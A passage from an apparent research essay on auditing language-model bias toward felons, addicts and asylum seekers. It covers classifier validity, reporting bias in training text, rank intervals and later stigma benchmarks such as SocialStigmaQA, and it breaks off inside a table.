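Where samples remain unequal, an auditor can rank descriptors by the lower end of the interval. In LLaMa, "drug-abusing" would then rank above "an Ashkenazi Jew", with a lower end of 52.8 per cent against 30. The descriptor published as highest would lose first place in at least six of the 17 runs. In the largest OPT, "hideous" (41.8 per cent) would rank above "an asylum seeker" (37.5), and in BLOOM with 1.7 billion parameters it would rank above "a felon". The tables omit everything below the top of each axis, so they don't show which descriptor would come first instead.

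This ranking puts the labels with the strongest evidence of a high rate at the top. But a badly treated group can rank low just because the auditor collected little text about it.

Shrinkage keeps the estimated rate but pulls it towards an average, and pulls harder when there is less data. A simple version is

shrunk rate = (k + mB) / (n + m)

where k is the number of negative completions, n the number of completions, B the background rate and m the weight given to the average. Take m = 20 for illustration. In LLaMa, six out of ten for "an Ashkenazi Jew" then becomes 36 per cent, while about 188 out of 320 for "drug-abusing" becomes 57. In practice, statisticians estimate m from the data, and it should be small if true rates differ greatly between descriptors.

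The estimate also depends on which average it is pulled towards. The background rate includes descriptors such as "left-handed", so pulling "an addict" towards it may make the estimate too low. An average over similar labels would be more sensible. Smith and colleagues already divide each axis into smaller groups. Their first list has one group for addictions, with eight terms including "alcoholic" and "junkie", and another for immigration status.

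### Intervals for ranks

An auditor can also report the range of ranks that the data allow for each descriptor. *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) describes a method with three steps:

1. Calculate an interval for every descriptor's rate, and make the intervals wide enough that all of them are likely to be right at once. For 774 descriptors and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each interval needs a confidence level of about 99.994 per cent.
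2. Find the highest rank a descriptor could have, by counting how many others have a lower end above its upper end.
3. Find the lowest rank it could have, by counting how many others have an upper end above its lower end.

The published 95 per cent intervals for LLaMa illustrate the comparison, though they are narrower than the method requires. The intervals for "an Ashkenazi Jew" (30 to 90) and "drug-abusing" (52.8 to 65.0) overlap, so either could rank first. The interval for "tannin" (15.9 to 26.3) lies below both, so it must rank third of the three.

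At the stricter level, eight negative completions out of ten give an interval of roughly 18 to 100 per cent, which is too wide to rank "an addict" above "blicket" in the largest GPT-2. The interval for "with a criminal background" in the largest BLOOM would be about 51 to 73 per cent, still well above every nonce word. The method is cautious because it guards against error in all 774 intervals together.

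*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) uses a test designed for comparing many averages with one another to give each candidate a range of possible ranks. Any candidate whose range includes first place could truly rank first, and an audit could report all such groups instead of a single most marginalised one. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) constructs such a set more directly, from the candidates whose scores are close enough to the highest. It also gives a corrected interval for the true value of the top scorer.

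*csranks* (2024) presents an R package that calculates confidence sets for ranks and for the top few candidates, such as the five highest. Its general guarantee for the top few holds only as samples grow large, so the package can't make a ranking based on ten completions per label reliable.

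## Does the score describe the completion or the label?

Even a precise negative rate can partly reflect the label rather than the model's text. If the regard classifier reacts to the word "felon" itself, it may score a completion about a felon's vegetable garden as negative. Esiobu and colleagues don't report enough about their scoring to show how often this happened, but their results do rule out the possibility that the label alone determines every score.

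### How the regard classifier learned to judge

Sheng, Chang and colleagues built the classifier in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019) because existing tools measured only sentiment, the overall tone of a text. Two popular sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, although most people think badly of pimps. A text's sentiment can also be the opposite of its regard for the person it describes. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment because the death is sad, but it shows positive regard for the man.

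To train the classifier, Sheng and colleagues selected 360 machine-written sentences about women, men, and Black, White, gay and straight people. They replaced the words for the group with "XYZ", changing "The woman had a job" to "XYZ had a job". Three annotators then judged how each sentence would affect most people's regard for XYZ. In the guidelines, being a doctor is a positive example, behaving "like a criminal in the interrogation" is a negative example, and working as a waitress is an example with no clear effect.

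Under these guidelines, regard changes only when a sentence gives new information about the person's own characteristics. For example, being fired usually lowers regard because it suggests that the person did something wrong, but being laid off or murdered by a neighbour does not.

By the same reasoning, "The asylum seeker was known for surviving torture" should not count as negative. The classifier may still get such sentences wrong, because it could learn little from its training data about the difference between misfortune and wrongdoing. The annotators' ratings of sentiment and regard had a correlation of 0.95 in templates such as "was known for", compared with 0.70 in templates about jobs, where 1 is a perfect match. A program could therefore do well on the "was known for" type of sentence just by reacting to unpleasant words.

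### What the 84 per cent accuracy covers

In 302 of the 360 sentences, a majority of annotators chose positive, negative or neutral. Sheng and colleagues trained the classifier on 212 of these, used 60 for development and kept 30 for the final test. The classifier was right on nearly 80 per cent of the test sentences.

Esiobu and colleagues cite a higher accuracy, 84 per cent. Sheng, Chang and colleagues report in their online code repository, *nlg-bias* (2019), that this figure is for a version they released in December 2020, trained on about 1,700 samples. Esiobu and colleagues give no separate accuracy for completions about felons, addicts or asylum seekers.

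Errors alone don't explain the gaps between labels. The measured negative rate is

measured rate = t × s + (1 − t) × f

where t is the true share of negative completions, s is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other completions that it wrongly marks as negative. Suppose that s is 84 per cent and f is 16 per cent for every descriptor. True rates of 10 and 60 per cent then become measured rates of about 23 and 57 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 34. Errors that affect all descriptors equally make a real gap look smaller. To create a gap where there is none, the classifier has to make different errors for different descriptors, as it would if it reacted to the word "felon".

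In the largest BLOOM model, the measured rate was about 62 per cent for "with a criminal background" and 17 per cent for the worst nonce word. If the true rate were 10 per cent for both, the classifier would have to mark nearly six in ten of the harmless completions about people with a criminal background as negative. That would be a severe failure, but no test in the audit rules it out.

### Whether the classifier received the descriptor

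Esiobu and colleagues write that the classifier scored "continuations", which suggests that it received only the text the model added. However, they don't say whether it also received the prompt, or whether they masked the descriptor as Sheng and colleagues had done. Masking and scoring the completion alone were both existing practices at the time. The instructions for older versions of the regard classifier call for a second copy of the sentences with the group names masked. Hugging Face's *Evaluating Language Model Bias with 🤗 Evaluate* (2022), a guide from a company that hosts AI models and software, passes the classifier only the completions.

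If the classifier received only the completion, the label could not affect the score directly unless the model repeated it. But the classifier was trained on whole sentences about XYZ, and a fragment may not show whom it describes or what it means for them. In the Hugging Face guide's example, one of three completions about truck drivers concerns their risk of injury in a collision, which is no reason to think less of them. The guide still includes it in a comparison where truck drivers score worse than chief executives.

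If the classifier received the whole sentence with the descriptor masked, the label could not leak into the score either, and the input would match the training data. But masking makes a completion that only repeats what the label implies look like new negative information. "The felon was known for his conviction" contains no new information about the man, but "XYZ was known for his conviction" does, and a careful annotator would mark it as negative.

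If the classifier received the whole sentence, including the descriptor, the label could raise the score by itself. The masking in the training data would not prevent this, because it covered only words for gender, race and sexual orientation. In a training sentence, a word such as "criminal" could appear only as part of the description of XYZ, where it was good evidence of low regard. In "The criminal worked as", the word is part of the prompt and is there before the model writes anything.

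Even for "with a criminal background", the label can't fully explain the score, because the classifier did not mark about 120 of the 320 completions as negative. The rate for a single descriptor also varied between models. For "hideous", it was about 40 per cent in BLOOM with 1.1 billion parameters and about 52 per cent in BlenderBot 3 with 30 billion. The templates and the classifier were the same, so the difference must come from what the models wrote.

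### Four completions about a felon

The table shows four invented completions of "The felon was known for". Its last two columns give the verdicts one would expect from a regard classifier, not test results.

| Completion | What it adds to the label | Descriptor hidden | Descriptor visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "his vegetable garden" | a harmless detail | neutral or positive | possibly negative |
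| "having been convicted of a serious crime" | nothing, because "felon" entails it | negative | negative |
| "stealing from every employer he ever had" | a stereotyped accusation | negative | negative |
| "being worthless scum" | an insult | negative | negative |

With the descriptor hidden, the negative rate is 75 per cent, although only two of the four completions contain anything bad about the man that was not already in the prompt. With the descriptor visible, the rate could reach 100 per cent. Neither figure distinguishes the conviction, which the prompt entails, from the theft or the insult, which are stereotyped, even though the two kinds of content differ morally.

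A toxicity classifier would probably flag the insult but could miss the accusation of theft. A classifier that relies on individual words might also flag praise, such as "helping teenagers stay out of prison", because it contains the word "prison".

The problem differs between the three kinds of label. Much of what "felon" and "addict" mean is negative by the annotators' standard, so a model that only restates the definition will have a high negative rate. Being an asylum seeker implies no fault, so a high rate for that label needs another explanation, such as hostile completions, a reaction to the label, or a classifier that scores descriptions of suffering as descriptions of bad character.

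### What human raters confirmed

Esiobu and colleagues had crowd workers rate the regard in at least 540 completions from each version of two models, the largest GPT-2 and the largest BlenderBot 3. The versions differed in their method of reducing bias. Besides self-debiasing, the researchers tried prompting, which adds an instruction to the model's input, and adversarial triggering, which adds a string of tokens found by automated search. The table compares the workers' ratings with the classifier's results on the same kind of prompt.

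| Model | Method | Negative according to workers | Negative according to classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none | 22% | 25.1% |
| GPT-2 | prompting | 16% | 20.3% |
| GPT-2 | self-debiasing | 13% | 18.5% |
| GPT-2 | adversarial triggering | 15% | 18.2% |
| BlenderBot 3 | none | 23% | 34.6% |
| BlenderBot 3 | prompting | 13% | 20.0% |
| BlenderBot 3 | self-debiasing | 20% | 33.1% |

Every method reduced negative regard by both the workers' ratings and the classifier's scores, although the workers' ratings for BlenderBot 3 with self-debiasing did not differ significantly from those for the original. The classifier's figure was higher than the workers' in all seven rows, and was one and a half times theirs for the unmodified BlenderBot 3.

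The classifier agreed only moderately with the workers on individual completions. For negative regard, the correlation between its scores and their ratings was 0.43 for the unmodified GPT-2 and 0.45 for the unmodified BlenderBot 3. Some of this disagreement probably comes from variation in the human ratings, since Sheng and colleagues' three annotators often differed. Averages over many completions can still be useful when individual scores are unreliable, provided that the errors don't depend on the group.

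All the completions that workers rated for regard came from prompts about gender, race and sexual orientation. Their ratings support using the classifier to compare versions of a model on those prompts, but don't directly support using it to compare "a felon" with "blicket". Dhamala and colleagues also reported that automatic metrics agreed with crowd workers, but their dataset, BOLD, doesn't cover labels for criminal record, addiction or immigration status either.

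### Toxicity classifiers and group names

A classifier can react to the name of a group. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Google showed that a toxicity classifier trained on comments by Wikipedia editors gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in about 3 per cent of the toxic comments but 0.5 per cent of all comments, and the classifier had learned to treat it as a sign of abuse. Adding harmless text containing such words to the training data reduced the problem.

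This history matters more for the audit's toxicity datasets than for the ranking of felons, addicts and asylum seekers, which is based on regard. The Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, scored only RealToxicityPrompts, the one dataset that yields no ranking, so later changes to the service don't affect any group's results.

The regard classifier could nevertheless make the same kind of mistake. "Felon" and "addict" probably occur in unfavourable text even more often than the names of minority groups do. Their negative association is also harder to correct for, because it comes partly from what the words mean. A classifier trained to ignore "gay" loses nothing relevant to whether a comment is abusive, but one trained to ignore "criminal" would miss the insult when a model calls an asylum seeker a criminal.

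### How to separate the label from the completion

The quickest check is to score the prompt without any completion. If "The felon was known for" scores as more negative than "The librarian was known for", the label itself is affecting the score. But an unfinished sentence is unlike the text the classifier was trained on, so it is better to add the same harmless endings to every label. With the ending "his vegetable garden", for example, the felon and the librarian should get the same score.

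An auditor can then swap descriptors after the model has written its completions. Suppose that a model completes the same templates for felons and librarians, and that the classifier scores each set of completions twice, once after each label. With invented results, the negative rates might be:

| | Completions written for "felon" | Completions written for "librarian" |
|---|---|---|
| Scored after "The felon" | 65% | 30% |
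| Scored after "The librarian" | 45% | 10% |

An ordinary audit that passes whole sentences to the classifier would report 65 per cent for felons and 10 for librarians, a gap of 55 points. In the swap, the librarian completions rise from 10 to 30 per cent when the classifier reads them as descriptions of a felon, so 20 of those points come from the label and the other 35 from the completions. In real data the two parts may not simply add together, since a classifier may react more strongly to some combinations of label and completion than to others.

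Masking the descriptor in both sets would give a similar estimate and avoid implausible sentences, such as one about a librarian's parole officer. Neither method removes content that the descriptor entails, so the 35 points in the example include completions that only restate the conviction, which look worse without the word "felon".

Human raters can separate the effect of the completion from that of the label if they see the full sentence and judge whether the completion adds anything bad to the label. But raters may themselves think badly of felons, so some of them should rate copies with the label masked. A difference between the two sets of ratings would show how far the label affects people's judgement. Esiobu and colleagues warn that crowd workers may not understand what harms a community they don't belong to, and this applies to raters who have never had a criminal record or claimed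 asylum.

A language model can do the same sorting on a larger scale, given written definitions of entailed, stereotyped and insulting content. These categories are more useful to an auditor than negative regard alone. *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias in Generated Free Response Text* (2025) describes open-ended answers as far harder to evaluate than fixed-choice ones, and suggests that suitable metrics will depend more on the context and goal. An auditor would therefore need to compare the model's judgements with human ratings specifically on completions about felons, addicts and asylum seekers. The auditor would also need to run the swap test, because a language model that associates felons with theft when it writes may do so when it judges.

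## Why do models continue these labels negatively?

A base model learns to continue text the way its training data does, so explaining its negative completions starts with how people write about felons, addicts and asylum seekers. Some of the negativity follows from what the labels mean. Much of the rest probably comes from writers using these labels mainly when something has gone wrong. Esiobu and colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributes, and the evidence is better for "felon" than for the other two labels.

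### Content that follows from the label

The prompt "The felon was known for" already implies a crime, and a coherent continuation usually stays on that subject, just as "The violinist was known for" leads to music. A prompt about an addict likewise implies drug dependence. A prompt about an asylum seeker leads to persecution, a journey or a legal case. Those topics are unhappy but don't discredit the person, so the meaning of "asylum seeker" explains less of its negative rate than the meanings of "felon" and "addict" do of theirs.

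However, a model trained on ordinary text will rarely just repeat the definition. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), note that people tend to leave out whatever follows from something they have already said. A writer who calls a woman a Canadian citizen is unlikely to add that she comes from Canada, but may well mention it if she comes from Egypt. Similarly, writers rarely say that a felon has a conviction. They say what the felon did, such as robbing a bank.

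A model that has learned this pattern will supply a specific crime. That crime is a guess, though it reads like a restatement of the label, and it can be much worse than the truth.

### When writers use the label

Gordon and Van Durme write mainly about reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They illustrated it with word counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 0.7 million. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time".

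Their figures on accidents show how large the gap can be. The United States had about 4.3 million car crashes in 2006 and 83 plane crashes. The web text mentioned car crashes about 1.7 million times and plane crashes about 600,000 times, or 0.4 mentions per car crash and about 7,300 per plane crash.

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the gap. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more, so they leave out what everyone knows. The other is that people write about what interests them. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), a later paper on how well models tell likely events from unlikely ones, similarly notes that writers take common events for granted and discuss unusual ones at length.

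Labels for people probably depend more on another of Grice's maxims, relation, which is that speakers should be relevant. A restaurant critic who praises a chef has no reason to mention his 1998 fraud conviction, but a reporter does if the police arrest him for fraud again. The review calls him "a chef" and the news story calls him "a felon", so a model trained on both learns nothing about felons from the praise. This extends Gordon and Van Durme's reasoning to labels for people, since their own examples concern events, accidents and body parts.

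The argument applies less well to the other two labels. People in recovery groups call themselves addicts, and others joke about being chocolate addicts, so the word also appears in sympathetic and trivial contexts. An asylum seeker's status affects where they may live and whether they may work, so writers have reasons to mention it in stories unrelated to wrongdoing.

### A model can fit the text and misdescribe the people

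Most people with felony convictions in the United States rarely appear in text as felons. Shannon, Uggen and colleagues (2017) estimated in *The Growth, Scope, and Spatial Distribution of People With Felony Records* that 19 million people, or 8 per cent of adults, had a felony conviction in 2010. About 14.5 million of them had finished their sentences, including any probation or parole, and fewer than four in ten of the 19 million had ever been to prison.

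There is no official count of people who have completed a felony sentence. The researchers therefore took the number of people leaving supervision each year since 1948 and subtracted those likely to have died, been deported or returned to the criminal justice system. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of return. They assumed that 41 per cent of people leaving prison would return within three years.

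The Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for the clearing of criminal records, adapted the same method to produce a newer estimate. Its *Population Estimates to Maximize Policy Impact* (2024) estimates that 21.4 million people with felony convictions were neither in custody nor on state supervision in 2019, including 15.7 million whose convictions were for non-violent offences.

A simple calculation shows how a model can predict text about felons well and still describe them badly. Take all the facts that someone could report about people with felony convictions, apart from the convictions themselves. Let p be the share of these facts that reflect badly on the person. Let a be the probability that a bad fact appears in text with the word "felon" attached, and b the same probability for any other fact. The share of bad facts in text about "felons" is then

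share in text = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose p is 5 per cent and a is 30 times b. Bad facts then make up 0.05 × 30 / (0.05 × 30 + 0.95), or about 61 per cent, of the facts in text. A model that matched this text perfectly would write something bad about a felon in about 61 per cent of its completions, although only 5 per cent of the facts about felons are bad. These numbers are invented, but a ratio of 30 is small compared with the difference in reporting rates between plane crashes and car crashes.

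Training pushes the model towards 61 per cent. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. In this example, a model that gives bad facts a probability of 61 per cent has an average penalty of about 0.96 bits, while one that gives them 5 per cent, the true rate among people, has an average penalty of about 2.67 bits. Because training reduces the penalty, it would move the second model away from the true rate.

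The calculation also shows that an audit cannot determine from the negative rate alone how much of it is due to the true share and how much to distortion. The largest BLOOM model, for example, had a negative rate of about 62 per cent for "with a criminal background". If the classifier scored the completions correctly, that rate could arise from a true share of 5 per cent distorted by a ratio of about 31, or from a true share of 20 per cent distorted by a ratio of about 6.5.

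### Whether larger models overcome reporting bias

Researchers disagree about whether larger models can correct for reporting bias. Earlier studies found that small models such as GPT-2 amplify it. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome the kinds of reporting bias that come from words occurring close together. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) takes the opposite view for models that work with both images and text, as its title indicates.

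This dispute may matter less for completions than it seems to. A model needs a fact about the world to answer a question about the typical colour of a banana, but it only has to produce more text to continue an unfinished sentence. It could answer correctly that most people with felony convictions are not in prison and still continue "The felon was known for" with a robbery, because sentences that begin this way usually end with a similar crime. In the Meta audit, such labels ranked first on the characteristics axis at every model size.

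### News, academic writing and online forums

Newspapers are an obvious source of negative text about people with convictions. Tabbert (2013) compared British and German press reports on crimes and trials and found that the reports do not portray offenders neutrally. Some of their wording implies guilt before a verdict.

American newspapers have also preferred short labels to longer descriptions. *People First* (Elderbroom, Rose and Towns, 2021) studied such labels for FWD.us, a group that campaigns for criminal justice reform. According to the Prison Journalism Project's *Prison Journalism Navigator*, FWD.us searched 2020 stories from eight newspapers and wire services and found more than 10,000 articles that used "inmate", "felon" or "offender", compared with 480 that used person-first terms. The count does not separate "felon" from the other two labels or show whether the articles were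 hostile.

Academic writers use labels nearly as consistently. Heilicher (2025) examined empirical articles in four criminology journals and estimated that the probability of an article using a label for people in the criminal justice system fell from 99 per cent in 2013 to 88 per cent in 2022.

Usage in the news may now be changing faster. The Marshall Project (2024), a criminal justice news organisation, reports that the Associated Press tells journalists in its 2024 stylebook not to use "felon", "convict" or "ex-con" as nouns. All the models in the Meta audit predate this advice. Its effect on later models is hard to predict, because if careful writers stop using these nouns, a larger share of the remaining uses will come from writers who intend them as insults.

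For asylum seekers and addicts, the argument that negative completions come from the training text relies more on general knowledge of public debate. British newspapers have often written about "bogus" asylum seekers, and political coverage tends to focus on disputed claims, border crossings and costs. Anti-drug campaigns have warned people about what addicts become. A model trained on such text would learn from many hostile sentences, but also from charity appeals, legal guidance and memoirs of recovery, and its completions would depend on the mixture.

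An experiment on online communities supports the general claim that the mixture matters. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, made six copies of one model, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each copy further on posts from a different source. The sources were:

- a stock-trading forum;
- several cryptocurrency forums;
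- posts about COVID-19 from across Reddit;
- a Reddit forum opposed to COVID-19 restrictions;
- a Muslim forum;
- a Christian forum.

Each copy received 1.5 to 2.8 million examples. The researchers then prompted all six with descriptions of different groups and compared the sentiment and toxicity of the replies. They mainly compared each copy's replies about different groups, so that a copy would not be penalised for coming from a generally rude forum.

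The biases differed in kind and strength between copies. Because all six started from the same model, the differences must come mainly from the added text. This is more direct evidence than a newspaper study can provide. However, the comparison covered traits such as gender, race and religion, and it relied on automatic classifiers, whose limitations Wald and Pfahler acknowledge.

### How often the descriptors appear in training data

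Another explanation is that models write badly about groups that rarely appear in their training data. Esiobu and colleagues looked for evidence of this in four collections of text: Common Crawl, OpenWebText2, Hacker News and the English Wikipedia. They calculated the share of documents containing each HolisticBias descriptor. They compared how these shares varied within four axes with the bias that Smith and colleagues had measured in two older dialogue models.

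| Axis | Average share of documents containing a descriptor | Variation in frequency (standard deviation) | Bias in DialoGPT | Bias in BlenderBot 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sex | 0.14% | 0.0055 | 2.61 | 7.47 |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.94% | 0.0214 | 3.09 | 5.78 |
| Religion | 0.34% | 0.0073 | 2.20 | 5.40 |
| Age | 0.82% | 0.0254 | 2.31 | 4.28 |

Esiobu and colleagues found no strong relationship between variation and bias. From the figures in the table, the correlation is about 0.26 for DialoGPT and −0.73 for BlenderBot 2.0. With only four axes, a correlation would have to reach about 0.95 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the comparison had little chance of detecting a real link.

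It also provides little evidence about felons, addicts and asylum seekers, because it left out the characteristics axis. The collections of text did not match the training data of the two dialogue models, as the researchers warn. Many descriptors also have other meanings. "White" is usually a colour, and "old" describes many things besides people.

Above all, the count measured only how often a word appears, not the words around it. If reporting bias is the cause, context matters more than frequency. "Felon" could be rare or common in the training data and still appear almost entirely in stories about crime.

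### What the template asks for

The templates may strengthen the effect of a label. "Was known for" introduces whatever makes a person notable, and the prompt has already supplied one notable fact. After "worked as", the next words are usually a job, which can easily be unrelated to the label. Completions about felons would therefore probably be more negative after "was known for" than after "worked as".

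The published results can't confirm this, because Esiobu and colleagues give one rate per descriptor, combined over all the templates. If half of the templates concerned reputation and half concerned work, the 62 per cent for "with a criminal background" could mean a rate of 62 per cent in both halves. At the extreme, it could also mean 100 per cent for reputation and 24 per cent for work. The highest rate for a nonce word in the same model was about 17 per cent over all templates, so in the extreme case the label would make little difference to completions about work.

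Templates about work can still elicit stereotypes. Kotek and colleagues asked a chat model for the jobs of people from various groups, and annotators marked a racial stereotype in 12.5 per cent of the answers about Latino people, such as "farm laborer" for a Latino man. The figure was 5.8 per cent for white people and 2.6 per cent when the prompt did not mention race.

Small changes in the wording of their prompts can also alter the task considerably. With "worked as", the model can invent a person. With "is likely to work as", it has to guess what is common, and with "is well suited to work as", it has to judge ability. A negative answer about a felon would mean something different in each case.

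Since every label goes into the same templates, the templates can only enlarge or reduce a difference that comes from the labels.

### The same labels in text about other groups

The association also runs in the other direction, with text about another group bringing up addiction or crime. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues studied this in online comments in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020). They started with 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21 per cent of which human raters had labelled toxic. They then built a sample of 15,436 comments in which half of those that mentioned mental illness and half of those that did not were toxic, so that differences in toxicity would not drive the result.

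Each word's score measures how over-represented it was in the comments about mental illness, and scores above 1.96 are statistically significant. "Homeless" scored 12.2, "guns" 8.4, "drugs" 6.2 and "addicts" 4.7. Words for care scored in a similar range, such as "treatment" at 9.6 and "therapy" at 4.2. Many of the comments may have been sympathetic, such as calls for better services for homeless people, but a model trained on them would still learn to associate these topics with mental illness.

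Hutchinson and colleagues also tested BERT, a model that predicts missing words. They gave it sentences such as "A person with depression is ___" and took its ten most likely words for the blank. They then scored the sentiment of each word in the sentence "A person is ___", so that the description of the disability would not affect the score. Most descriptions of disability produced more negative words than sentences that mentioned no disability. The test measured only sentiment, so it does not show that BERT called people with mental illness addicts or criminals.

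Sheng and colleagues' paper on the regard classifier opens with GPT-2 completions in which a Black man works as a pimp, a White man works as a police officer and a judge, and a gay person is known for dancing but also takes drugs. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such text occurs. In the Meta audit, "Black" had the highest rate of negative regard among the adjectives for race in the largest GPT-2 and in LLaMa at the higher temperature, but regard scores don't show whether the completions mentioned crime.

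Conviction rates are a weak defence of a completion that links Black men with crime. Shannon and colleagues estimated that 33 per cent of African American men had a felony conviction in 2010, compared with 13 per cent of all adult men. They warn that these figures measure punishment, not criminal behaviour, and that discrimination within the justice system contributes to the difference. Even on these figures, two thirds of African American men had no felony conviction, and about 64 per cent of people with one were not African American.

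## Do later tests and newer models show the same pattern?

In later tests, chat models still give some of their worst advice in response to the cluster of stigmas that includes drug use and a criminal record. Open insults have become rare in at least one leading chat model, but current models still write stories with stereotypes about poor people and immigrants. These tests can show whether the general pattern persists, but because none of them repeats the Meta audit's method with labels for crime, addiction and asylum, they can't show whether "a felon" or "an addict" would still rank first.

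### Early tests on the 93 stigmas

In 2023, Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan tested masked language models, which fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text, on 93 stigmas that Pachankis and colleagues had compiled. According to *SDARE-Bench*, the prompts adapted the Social Distance Scale, a questionnaire about how closely people are willing to associate with members of a group. For example, a prompt might leave out the word for how someone feels about a new neighbour with a given stigma. The predicted words showed bias against stigmatised groups.

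SocialStigmaQA, a benchmark that appeared later that year, instead tested the advice that models give. It has 37 short scenarios in which a user asks how to deal with someone who has one of the 93 stigmas. In one, an employer asks whether to hire a candidate. In another, a family doctor asks whether to refuse a new patient. The model answers "yes", "no" or "can't tell", and an answer key lists the biased reply to each question, "no" for the employer and "yes" for the doctor. The score is the share of answers that match the key, so "can't tell" never counts as biased.

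Each scenario has three versions that name a stigma. One is plain, one adds that the user would like to help people, and one adds that the user is unsure what to do. A fourth version leaves the stigma out and serves as a baseline. With 37 scenarios and 93 stigmas, that makes 10,323 prompts with a stigma (37 × 3 × 93) and 37 without, or 10,360 in all.

The baseline matters because a model may advise against hiring people whatever details the prompt gives about them. Suppose a model gives the biased answer to 20 per cent of the baseline prompts and 50 per cent of the prompts about drug users. Only the 30-point difference can then be due to the stigma. With only 37 baseline prompts, however, the 20 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

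In the first results, two large open models gave unfavourable answers to between 45 and 59 per cent of the questions, depending on prompting and sampling settings. Stigmas related to sex and drugs drew the highest rates of unfavourable answers. However, the answer key counts every refusal as bias, even for stigmas such as gang membership. An employer may have better reasons to hesitate over a gang member than over someone with facial scars, so a high rate can partly reflect what the label entails, as in the Meta audit.

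### The same questions for newer chat models

Gueorguieva and Caliskan gave the SocialStigmaQA prompts to three small chat models: IBM's Granite 3.0, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. They removed the "can't tell" option and told the models to answer yes or no, then explain. They counted any other reply as unbiased. Granite gave biased answers 24.6 per cent of the time, Llama 33.5 per cent and Mistral 32.9 per cent.

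Among the five clusters of stigmas, the rate was 60 per cent for the "threatening" cluster, which includes a criminal record, and 11 per cent for the "sociodemographic" cluster, which includes old age.

This result supports the Meta audit's finding on crime and drug labels, and it does not depend on a regard classifier because the score comes from a yes or no answer. But 60 per cent is an average over the whole cluster and all the scenarios, so the rate for a criminal record alone could be well above or below it.

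Gueorguieva and Caliskan also examined features of the stigmas and found that peril, as rated by people, was most strongly linked to biased answers. Its correlation with the share of biased answers was 0.65 across stigmas and models. Models also gave more biased answers about stigmas that people see as temporary than about those they see as lasting.

The models' own ratings of how visible a stigma is were a third predictor, with a correlation of 0.55, but these ratings are hard to interpret because they don't measure what an observer could see. On a scale from 0 (easy to conceal) to 6 (impossible to conceal), people rated a past abortion 0.11, while Granite rated it 4.52. People rated being in a wheelchair 5.69, while the models' average rating was 2.8.

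The gap between the clusters has at least two possible explanations. Gueorguieva and Caliskan suggest that developers have worked to reduce bias against legally protected groups, which would lower the rate for age and ethnicity but do little for criminal records. Labels in the threatening cluster may also imply a relevant risk more often, so the models treat them as relevant to the decision. Both explanations could be true, and the cluster averages can't distinguish between them.

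### How much the answer format matters

*SDARE-Bench* also used SocialStigmaQA, but kept "can't tell" as an option. It found stigma in 2.37 per cent of answers, less than a tenth of the rates for the three small models.

Newer or larger models could account for some of this difference, but probably not all of it, because a version of Mistral 7B appears in both studies. If the 2.37 per cent is an average over the eight models in *SDARE-Bench*, no single model can have scored above 19 per cent, even if the other seven scored zero. In the other study, Mistral 7B scored 32.9 per cent when it had to answer yes or no.

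Neither format shows the answer a user would normally receive. A model can score perfectly by always answering "can't tell", which doesn't help the employer. When it has to say yes or no, it may pick an answer that it would have qualified in ordinary conversation.

### What guardrail models catch

Developers often add a guardrail model, a separate program that checks a user's message for harmful content before the main model answers. Gueorguieva and Caliskan ran each chat model's guardrail on all 10,360 prompts. They then recalculated the bias rate as if every flagged prompt had produced an unbiased answer.

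| Guardrail | Prompts flagged for any reason | Prompts flagged for hate or bias | Biased answers before | Biased answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7.6% | 0.4% | 33.5% | 32.1% |
| Mistral Moderation | 23.5% | 6.1% | 32.9% | 25.1% |
| Granite Guardian | 31.9% | 0.8% | 24.6% | 14.2% |

The guardrails rarely identified bias as the problem. Granite Guardian produced the largest improvement with its general "harm" setting, while its social bias setting lowered the rate only from 24.63 to 24.60 per cent. Llama Guard classified a prompt about someone who has "sex for money" as a sex crime, which suggests it reacted to keywords.

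The "after" column also makes the guardrails look better than they are, because blocking a question does not produce better advice. An employer who asks in good faith about a candidate with a criminal record would get no answer.

In *Auditing LLM Responses to Harmful Stereotypes Targeting Mental Health Groups*, Dutta, Magu and colleagues (2026) asked a range of open models to justify stereotypes about people with mental health conditions. Several widely used models endorsed the stereotypes, and common moderation tools often missed the discriminatory replies. A low count of flagged text is therefore weak evidence that a model treats a stigmatised group fairly.

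### Replies to users who express stigma

In ordinary conversation, users often bring their own opinions about the person they describe. For example, a landlord might write, "He's in recovery, so I can't trust him with the flat. Help me turn him down politely." A model that drafts the letter helps the landlord exclude someone because of a past addiction, even though it insults nobody.

*SDARE-Bench* tests this kind of exchange. It contains 1,138 messages from a single user and 1,388 group conversations, in which four people take eight turns and then ask for advice or wording. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the material with guidance from experts, and five filters removed anything openly abusive. Some items are controls that use the same scenarios without the stigma.

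The replies came from eight open models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,392 replies labelled by experts, and it found stigma in 31 per cent of replies to single users and 69 per cent of replies to groups. These averages include the controls, so the rates for items that express stigma are higher.

The user's role made a large difference. The table shows the share of replies to single users that expressed stigma.

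| Role of the user | Replies that expressed stigma |
|---|---|
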